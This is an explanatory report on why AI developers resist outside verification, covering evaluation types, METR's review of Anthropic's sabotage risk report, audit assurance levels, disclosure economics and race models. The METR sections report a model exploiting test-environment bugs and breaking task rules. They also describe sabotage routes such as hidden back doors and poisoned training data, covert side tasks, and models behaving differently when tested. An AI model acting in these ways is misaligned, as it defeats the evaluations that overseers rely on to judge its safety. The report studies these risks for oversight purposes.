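# Why AI developers resist third-party verification: competition, secrecy and regulatory capture

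## What third-party verification of AI involves

In third-party verification of AI, a body outside an AI company tests how the company's models behave or checks whether the company's claims about their safety are true. It mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies test their own models and publish some of the results. Many also publish a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over an AI system. Outsiders see little of the evidence behind the test results or the frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is also true of some insiders, including board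 members and employees who cannot see the safety work.

Third-party verification of AI is a young practice, and people in the field use "assessment", "evaluation" and "audit" for overlapping activities. Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy warn in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) that assessors still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they want to measure.

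### Behavioural evaluations, compliance audits and adequacy reviews

In a behavioural evaluation, an outsider gives the model tasks or prompts and records what it does. METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, did this in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model (METR 2026). METR set it software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate depended on how METR counted the unusually high share of runs in which the model exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of the task. Counting those runs as failures gave about 11 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270, and leaving them out gave 71, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR treated none of these as a robust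 measurement. It still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research, relying on the long-run trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

In a compliance audit, an outside reviewer checks whether a company followed the law or its own safety framework. For example, Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to commission a third party about once a year to review whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The reviewer might check whether Anthropic published a risk report every three to six months and whether the chief executive approved each one. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it does not assess whether the models were safe enough to release, and a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

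In an adequacy review, an outside reviewer judges whether a company's safeguards, and its reasons for trusting them, are good enough, regardless of the company's own framework. This relies more on expert judgement than on a checklist, and competent reviewers can disagree. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is an unusually well-documented example, with dates for most of the steps.

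### One assessment from contract to publication

METR's job was to judge Anthropic's argument that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 acting on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's report covered eight routes to such an outcome, including back doors hidden in code and poisoned training data for later models.

Anthropic and METR had a mutual non-disclosure agreement, under which Anthropic would review METR's text before publication. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. A developer can refuse at this stage by not signing an agreement, and the evaluator cannot override that refusal. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier statement of METR's plans, lists companies' willingness to grant access among the things METR's work as an auditor would depend on.

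Anthropic's current policy gives the company similar discretion. The company aims for outside review in general but commits to a full review in only two situations. The first is when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, requests one. The second is when a risk report covers models able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether a report fits that description. The company also picks the reviewer, subject to the trust's approval and to rules against financial ties.

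Anthropic largely chose the scope of METR's review, since it wrote the report under review. That report covered only sabotage by the model. METR could challenge any step of the argument, and it proposed adding the assumption, which Anthropic had left out, that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. Its review did not extend to the rest of the company. A developer that narrows the scope in this way can leave readers with a false impression without anyone making a false statement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how an auditor could find a flagship product well controlled and miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

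On 11 February 2026 Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points in a shared Slack channel, and some of the answers reassured it enough to withdraw or downgrade several criticisms. In another answer, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments on the model's skill at covert side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated that skill. This left METR slightly less worried about the skill but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in other experiments. The review depended on Anthropic's cooperation. A developer can narrow an assessment by withholding documents or delay it by answering slowly, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed.

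For test results, METR used time-horizon measurements it had made for other purposes and preliminary results from unreleased evaluations. One of its main objections was that Anthropic had too little evidence of its own about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied chiefly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

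When an evaluator runs its own tests, the developer decides which versions of the model to hand over, and when. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without guardrails, and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning text the model produces before an answer). Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had already been public for weeks when METR finished its work, so no finding could have delayed the launch. METR acknowledged that those weeks without a major incident had made it more confident in its conclusion.

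METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February. Anthropic revised its own report and returned it on 3 March, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor criticisms. This is a normal and useful result of review, and METR listed the dropped points in an appendix so that readers could follow the exchange. The next day, METR submitted its text for publication review, in which Anthropic had the power to edit METR's words. METR reworded one point that revealed too much about how scale and training had changed since the previous model, and Anthropic did not use its veto. The published review agreed with Anthropic's overall estimate of the risk but found several supporting claims weak without more experiments, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

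Outsiders cannot easily judge how much these editing rights matter, because they see only the edited text. METR's own accounts suggest that developers have used the rights lightly. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the cuts to its earlier evaluation of GPT-5 covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of model reasoning, and background on an interim report, and that none affected the conclusions. Nor have the rights prevented METR from publishing unfavourable verdicts. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its judgement that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on AI research and development.

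OpenAI could legally have blocked METR from publishing any conclusion about the risks of GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic now promises to let reviewers publish anything that is not confidential.

### Access levels and assurance levels

With black-box access, an evaluator can send a model prompts and read its outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and internal activations. Grey-box access is anything in between. An evaluator may also need to see the company's incident reports and decision records and interview its staff.

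Some assessors work with none of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies on their published frameworks. It gave one company half marks on outside replication because the company promised to share materials and consult experts but did not commit to letting third parties reproduce or audit its results. As of December 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. Deeper access brings a risk of leaks, which evaluators try to limit. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename.

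Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit can tell how much weight its conclusions will bear.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Standard tests turned up no dangerous capability, and the paperwork shows no glaring gap | Differences between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
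| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal safety documents, staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure, in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
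| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 matters most because auditors only try to detect deception from AAL-3 upwards. An auditor working at AAL-2 can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but assumes that the company is not actively lying. The standard for AAL-4 comes from the verification of arms control treaties. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They described AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice at the time, and counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report among the first audits to reach it. They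 thought AAL-3 would be very difficult to achieve and AAL-4 infeasible without further research.

The scheme is a proposal, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that its cost figures are loose estimates. Several of them work for organisations that could supply such audits, including METR and Apollo Research.

### Who does the work, and who requires it

Non-profit evaluators carry out much of the testing that draws on non-public information. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donations provide most of its funding, and it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free model access. Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose staff have found problems before release that developers then fixed. Governments can also act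 on what they learn. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the US government before launch and, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), limited the first release to a small group of partners at the government's request.

Accounting and security firms are more established in checking information security than in checking model safety. Anthropic has outside certification for its information security, and OpenAI has committed to third-party audits of its security controls. For audits of safety frameworks, Homewood and colleagues proposed the Big Four accounting firms, alone or paired with an evaluator such as METR, and listed security firms such as NCC Group as another option. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, concedes that few organisations can yet assess frontier models rigorously and securely.

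Most of these checks are voluntary, and developers decide when to bring in an assessor and how deep the assessment goes. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts twelve companies with safety frameworks and traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to those frameworks. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any. Compulsory audits are still disputed in discussions of Illinois's SB 315, the White House accord, and proposals for governments to license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess developers.

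### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation towards the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. In arguments about AI audits, critics use the term for two accusations that are in tension with each other.

Some accuse AI companies of using political influence to weaken audit rules, for instance by persuading lawmakers to delete a requirement, postpone it, or let each developer choose its own auditor. Others accuse the leading companies of wanting audit rules, because large firms can absorb an expense that small rivals cannot. The economic reasoning behind the second accusation is plausible. Homewood and colleagues note that some costs of a compliance review stay the same whatever its scope, which may make reviews unaffordable for smaller companies.

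A company that lobbies to block a compulsory audit is not, on that occasion, using audits to burden its rivals, so evidence for one accusation often counts against the other. The same company could still do both over time, for example by backing a mild rule that it already meets in order to head off a stricter one. Judging either accusation requires knowing which rule a company supported, what that rule would have cost it and its competitors, and what alternative lawmakers were considering. Auditor capture is a separate problem, in which an auditor loses its independence to the company that selects it, pays it or grants it access. It can occur even under a rule that no company helped to write.

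## When a company gains from having its claims checked

Most outside checks of AI models are voluntary, so a developer will tend to accept one only when it expects to benefit. A well-known argument in economics is that good companies should nearly always expect to benefit, and that the rest will feel pressure to follow them. The argument fits AI poorly, but the ways it fails explain much of the resistance.

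### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the following argument in 1981. Suppose sellers know how good their products are, buyers do not, and any seller can prove its quality for free. If nobody offers proof, buyers will pay only what an average product is worth. That is too little for the seller of the best product, so it offers proof. Buyers then know that the best product is not among the unproven ones, and they will pay less for those. The second-best seller is now underpaid, so it offers proof too, and the process continues until only the worst seller has no reason to do so. Buyers therefore assume that any seller who offers no proof has a product of the lowest quality.

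Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the research, call this the unravelling result. If it held for AI, a developer that turned away a credible auditor would in effect be admitting that its safety claims were the weakest on the market, and lawmakers could leave the matter alone. But the result rests on eight assumptions, several of them strong:

- Products differ along one well-defined dimension of quality.
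- Each seller knows its own quality completely, and buyers do not.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- The market is a monopoly or is competitive, and rival sellers do not react strategically to one another.
- Buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality.
- Buyers all have the same preferences.
- Buyers draw the correct conclusion when a seller stays silent.
- Everyone knows how quality varies across the market.

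### Adding a cost

*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) drops the assumption that disclosure is free. If sellers must pay to prove their quality, only those above a certain quality will do so.

A small example shows where the line falls. Let quality *q* be uniform between 0 and 1, let buyers pay exactly the quality they expect, and let verification cost *c*. Suppose that firms above some threshold *t* verify and firms below it stay silent. A firm that verifies receives *q* − *c*. Buyers know that the silent firms are spread evenly between 0 and *t*, so they pay each of them the average, *t*/2. A firm exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

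*t* − *c* = *t*/2, and therefore *t* = 2*c*.

| Cost of verification | Firms that stay silent | Price a silent firm receives | What a perfect firm would keep after verifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or more | All | 0.5 | 0.5 or less |

As the cost of proving quality rises, better firms also stay silent, so buyers judge silence less harshly. At a cost of 0.3, a firm of quality 0.55 stays silent, and buyers cannot distinguish it from the worst firm. At 0.5, even a perfect firm gains nothing by proving its quality.

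An AI developer that has its claims checked must pay the auditor and commit staff time, and it also risks launch delays, leaks and lawsuits. The cheapest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which is little to a company that trains frontier models. If these burdens deter such a company from having its claims checked, the main one must be something other than the auditor's fee.

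More firms stay silent when customers care little about quality, just as they do when verification costs more. If buyers pay only a fraction *v* of what quality is worth, the threshold becomes 2*c*/*v*. With a cost of 0.05, 10% of firms stay silent if buyers pay full value, and all of them do if buyers pay only a tenth of it.

The example also helps explain why companies that submit to checks might still prefer that no one was checked. When verification costs 0.1, a firm of quality 0.55 verifies and keeps 0.45, but it would have received 0.5 if nobody had verified. Every firm of quality below 0.6 is worse off in the same way, including half of the firms that verify. Average earnings after verification costs fall from 0.5 to 0.42, and the products are no better than before.

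This is roughly why Jovanovic concluded that markets produce too much disclosure and that governments should not require it. His conclusion is a fair point for opponents of compulsory audits, but it requires conditions that AI does not meet. Jovanovic warned that it seemed to depend on special features of his economic model, especially the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent their quality. The example above also leaves out improvements that firms make because someone will check, and harm to people other than the buyer and seller.

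### Where AI departs from the theory

Buyers of AI cannot easily compare outside reports, because evaluators test different risks, with different access, on different versions of a model, and present their results in different formats. Even a single figure, such as METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, can change greatly with the method of counting. A careful developer that has a report therefore gains little advantage over a careless one that has none. Dranove and Jin cite several theoretical papers in which weak sellers can disclose nothing without being penalized, because buyers ignore disclosed information, misunderstand it or overestimate sellers that disclose nothing.

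A developer may not even know which result counts as good. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) concerns companies that are unsure of their audience's preferences. A high score on a hacking test might attract a security firm and alarm a regulator.

The risks often fall on people other than the customers. A business that buys a coding assistant wants working code and wants its own data kept safe. It has much less reason to pay extra for a lower chance that a stranger will use the same model to make a weapon, because nearly all of the victims would be other people. In the example, *v* is close to zero for the severe risks that safety frameworks address, and much higher for information security. That would help explain why outside checks of information security are more established.

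A developer can also commission several assessments and publish only the most flattering, whereas the unravelling argument assumes that a seller either proves its quality or says nothing. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which this selection biases the published ratings even though every rater is honest. If a company obtains three unbiased ratings with independent, normally distributed errors and publishes the highest, it overstates its quality on average by about 0.85 standard deviations of the rating error. Buyers could correct for this only if they knew how many assessments had taken place. Contracts that let a developer block publication make that harder to know, even if the developer never does so.

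Developers also don't fully know how good their own models are. Anthropic, for example, had only thin evidence about the limits of Claude Opus 4.6. Testing might reassure a company, or it might turn up something that the company then has to fix or explain. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose whatever it found. This is an argument against rules that require companies to publish every test result but don't require them to test, because such rules reward companies for not looking for problems.

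Bad news from one company can hurt sales across its industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why all cigarette manufacturers were reluctant to disclose long-term harm, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. If an audit found that even the most careful AI developer could not rule out a catastrophe, the whole industry could lose sales, including the developer that volunteered for the audit.

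### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurants come much closer to the textbook conditions, and the best-known test is in Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. Within a month the county voted to give every restaurant a standard card showing its hygiene inspection grade, starting in January 1998. A score of 90 or more earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card immediately. Others took months to do so, and until then their restaurants could hide a poor grade.

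In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) used these differences in timing to estimate the effect of the cards. They combined inspection results and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 with hospital admissions across California. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by about 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C.

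Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points out of 100 where restaurants had to display their grades and by 3.25 where display was voluntary. Scores bunched at exactly 90, enough for an A, which suggests that some of the rise came from inspectors overlooking a fault or two. But violations involving the building itself, such as poor ventilation, would be harder for an inspector to ignore, and these fell by the equivalent of 19%.

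Jin and Leslie were cautious about treating the similar gains under voluntary display as support for unravelling, because restaurants may have been preparing for compulsory display. Diners may also have misread a missing grade card. Where display was voluntary, revenue did not differ significantly between grades. They suggested that news coverage had stressed the compulsory rule, so diners assumed a restaurant without a card had not yet been inspected.

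The years before 1998 are even stronger evidence against the theory. Inspectors already produced scores, and any restaurant could have displayed its own in the window for the price of a poster. Jin and Leslie describe the result as zero disclosure. They thought the reason might have been the lack of a standard format that every restaurant could use. AI developers don't have a standard format either.

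The study is best known for another finding, that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% under compulsory display and 13% under voluntary display. That finding has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and added laboratory-confirmed cases. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, linked mainly to contaminated eggs, had hit southern California before the cards were introduced and was already receding. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by about 41% in Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

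Ho and colleagues then applied the original statistical model to the other southern counties, as if they had introduced the cards, and found an effect of the same size. When they compared Los Angeles with those counties and corrected the model, the effect disappeared. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline was still pronounced when Los Angeles was compared with central and northern California, though not with the rest of the south. They suggested that the cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Ho and colleagues had tested for this spillover and found no significant effect. A spillover would also not easily explain why Orange County improved more than Los Angeles.

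So the cards may not have prevented any illness. But Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue. Diners gave more business to restaurants with good grades once they could read the grades at a glance, and that effect on revenue is what matters to a company deciding whether to be checked.

### What AI developers have done voluntarily

In 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have both staff and outsiders red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to expose dangerous behaviour. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%.

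All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk area named in the commitments. They were also the only two to share non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave government testers direct access to their models. Eight companies scored zero on offering rewards to outsiders who report flaws. This pattern is close to what the theory predicts when customers pay for capability but not safety.

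The scores measure published evidence, so a company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would still score badly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that some secrecy about security is reasonable, but they argue that companies could probably publish more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Agreement giving US government testers access, end of 2024 | Pilot risk assessment with METR | Safety index, summer 2026 |
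|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Yes | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google | 77% | None found | Yes | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | None found | None listed | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | None found | Yes | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | None found | Yes | Fourth of nine |
| Apple | 13% | None found | None listed | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | Not scored | None listed | Fail |
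| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Not scored | None listed | Fail |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not scored | None listed | Fail |

The grades in the last column come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which put OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it had worked with a variety of outside testers. Anthropic led the other five categories. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the underlying scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. The companies with the most outside testing on record also have the best grades, as the unravelling argument would suggest, but this match is partly circular because the index gives credit for outside testing.

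Voluntary openness has also declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much companies disclose about their models, reports that the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. According to the index, this is because they share an incentive to avoid a low score but have none to stand out with a high one. In the unravelling argument, the process starts because the best firm wants to stand out. Promises about conduct have weakened too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the safety index found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

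### The benefits that companies accept

Companies see some value in outside checks. By signing the White House commitments, they agreed to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, and they accepted a duty to earn the public's trust. Finding vulnerabilities and earning trust give a developer different reasons to cooperate.

A company gains from finding a fault early, as government testers have done before release, even if nobody else ever hears of it. This gives the company a good reason to let in a competent tester but no reason to let the tester publish, which may be why developers that welcome outside evaluators still control by contract what those evaluators can release.

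An audit builds trust only if it is published, and the value of that trust depends on who the customers are. The top three companies in the 2025 transparency index all sell mainly to other businesses, and such companies as a group (IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon) were considerably more transparent than those that sell to consumers. Business customers are probably more likely to ask for evidence and to read it. Dranove and Jin note that good independent reviews are most useful to companies without a strong brand, and mention the common view that *Consumer Reports* was critical to the success of Japanese carmakers in the United States in the 1970s. By that reasoning, a little-known AI developer has more to gain from a published audit than OpenAI or Google, which many buyers already trust. Brundage and colleagues list clearer and stronger incentives among the four things still needed to make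 audits normal at the leading companies.

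## Competition and the cost of waiting for an audit

An audit that must finish before launch takes time as well as money. If every developer waits six weeks, nobody falls behind, but a developer that waits alone gives its competitors six weeks to win its customers. A company can therefore sincerely favour audits for everyone and still decline to go first.

### A game between two firms

Suppose two developers each decide whether to have a new model audited before release. If both audit, each earns 8. If both skip the audit, each earns 5, because faulty models cause accidents that cost both firms money. If only one skips, it launches first and earns 10, while the other earns 4. These numbers are invented to illustrate the incentives.

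| What a firm earns | If its rival audits | If its rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | 8 | 4 |
| Skip | 10 | 5 |
| Skip, with a fine of 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Skip, when skipping alone pays only 7 | 7 | 5 |

If a firm expects its rival to audit, it can earn 8 by auditing or 10 by skipping. If it expects its rival to skip, it can earn 4 by auditing or 5 by skipping. Skipping earns more in either case, so both firms skip and earn 5, although each would have earned 8 if both had audited. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because a firm that believes its rival's promise to audit still gains 2 by breaking its own.

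A fine of 3 for skipping the audit makes auditing the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival audits, a firm earns 8 by auditing and 7 by skipping. If the rival skips, it earns 4 by auditing and 2 by skipping. Both firms therefore audit, neither pays the fine, and each earns 8, which gives each a reason to lobby for a penalty that would apply to itself. A fine of 1.5 would be too small. A firm would earn 8.5 by skipping while its rival audited, more than the 8 it would earn by auditing too. If both skipped, each would earn only 3.5, less than the 4 it would earn by auditing alone. Each firm would want to do the opposite of its rival, and probably only one of them would audit.

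Suppose instead that there is no fine, but a firm that skips the audit alone gets 7 rather than 10, perhaps because some customers avoid unaudited models. A firm will then audit if it expects its rival to audit, since 8 is more than 7, and skip if it expects its rival to skip, since 5 is more than 4. It is now stable for both firms to audit or for both to skip, because neither gains by changing its choice alone. This is a Stag Hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts.

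In a Stag Hunt, trust may be enough. If a firm thinks its rival will audit with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from auditing and 7*p* + 5(1 − *p*) from skipping, so auditing is better whenever *p* is above one half. With more competitors, the firm needs to trust each one more. If it had five rivals that decided independently, and just one of them skipping did as much damage as the single rival skipping does here, it would have to be about 87% sure of each of them.

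### The race model and the case for cooperation

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled the same pressure as a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Unlike simple profit-seekers, teams also have a level of enmity, which is how much they mind a rival winning safely. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and at 0, as good as its own.

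When two teams know each other's skill, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the follower is less willing to gamble on overtaking, and the leader can double its safety level to 0.4. If the lead then shrinks to 0.1, the leader has to return to 0.2.

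Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. This is a problem for supporters of outside testing, because rivals can use a published capability evaluation to judge how close they are. A report on a company's safeguards would reveal much less.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accepted that competition can reduce safety in this way, but argued that companies and governments can change the payoffs until cooperation is rational. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They pointed out that drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible reason was that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

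They identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely. In the two-firm game, these are:

- more confidence that the rival will audit (a higher *p*);
- a larger reward when both firms audit (more than 8);
- a smaller loss for a firm that audits alone (more than 4);
- a smaller reward for a firm that skips alone (less than 10);
- a worse outcome when both firms skip (less than 5).

Repetition also helps. Frontier developers release new models often, so a firm that skips an audit today may find that its rival skips the next one. The firm then gains 2 once and loses 3 in every later round. If each round matters to it at least 40% as much as the one before, skipping no longer benefits the firm. But this only works if the rival can tell that an audit was skipped and enough rounds remain. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress could make the contest more like a single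 round. That worry has become more pressing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

Askell and colleagues also assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledged research suggesting that latecomers often do better. If that is true of AI, companies overestimate what they lose by waiting.

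### How much time is at stake

Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the essay containing this estimate in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post. A moderate (AAL-2) audit takes months, so a developer that held back a release for one could lose its whole lead over its American rivals. If all the American companies waited together, they would probably still be ahead of the Chinese ones.

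In practice, developers give outside testers much less time than this. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers had far less time with models before release than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Many also had to share a single connection with other testers and soon reached its usage limits. The testers who described the shorter periods were anonymous, and the article doesn't link them to particular models, so it is weak evidence about any one company. But it fits what the two-firm game predicts when speed is valuable. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get little time and limited access because the testing is voluntary and they have to stay on good terms with the companies.

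Anthropic has shown that a leading company can wait. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how outsiders could tell whether a delay was a real sacrifice or a natural gap in the training schedule. Outsiders mostly can't tell unless someone inside the company can check.

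The delay may also have little effect on the pace of AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. A postponement that short would add little time for safety work, but it also suggests that a company can delay one training run without falling six weeks behind in its research. The estimate doesn't cover sales, and a company whose next model arrives late could still lose customers.

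Amodei has proposed a different kind of delay, in which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland projected that the longer wait would push back the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse. Lifland's estimate and Gould and Bostock's both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

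A limited (AAL-1) audit, which may need only weeks, could fit inside a 60-day wait. Evaluators can also start earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argues for testing during training because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before it is released. An audit that runs alongside development may delay the launch little or not at all. Delay is therefore a good argument against a long audit just before release, but a much weaker one against giving evaluators continuous access.

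### Which game AI developers are playing

Developers' public statements are consistent with both a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt. A company in either game could sensibly say "We will do it if everyone does." In July 2026, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That pressure exists in both games, but in a Stag Hunt it would disappear once each company expected the others to slow down too.

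Companies' actions are more informative. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, without waiting for competitors. The company has since begun working with them, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A firm in a Prisoner's Dilemma that cared only about profit would not have done this.

Amodei's explanation is that responsible practices attract talented recruits, and that rivals copy the practices once they start losing candidates over them. In the two-firm game, this would raise the payoff for auditing alone. If it rose from 4 to 6, a firm would audit even if it expected its rival to skip. The rival would still skip if the payoff for skipping alone stayed at 10. For the practice to spread, losing recruits would also have to reduce that payoff below 8. Amodei says that other companies become interested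 "almost without fail", but he is a chief executive describing his own company's influence, and the recent fall in transparency scores across the industry doesn't support his claim.

A company that cares about more than profit may still refuse to stop alone. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gave an example in which a fast, careful developer has about an 80% chance of a good outcome and each rival has about 60%. If the careful developer drops out, the others carry on and a good outcome becomes less likely. The reasoning is valid if the numbers are right, but every developer can believe that it is the careful one. That belief is close to what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which makes the race more dangerous in their model.

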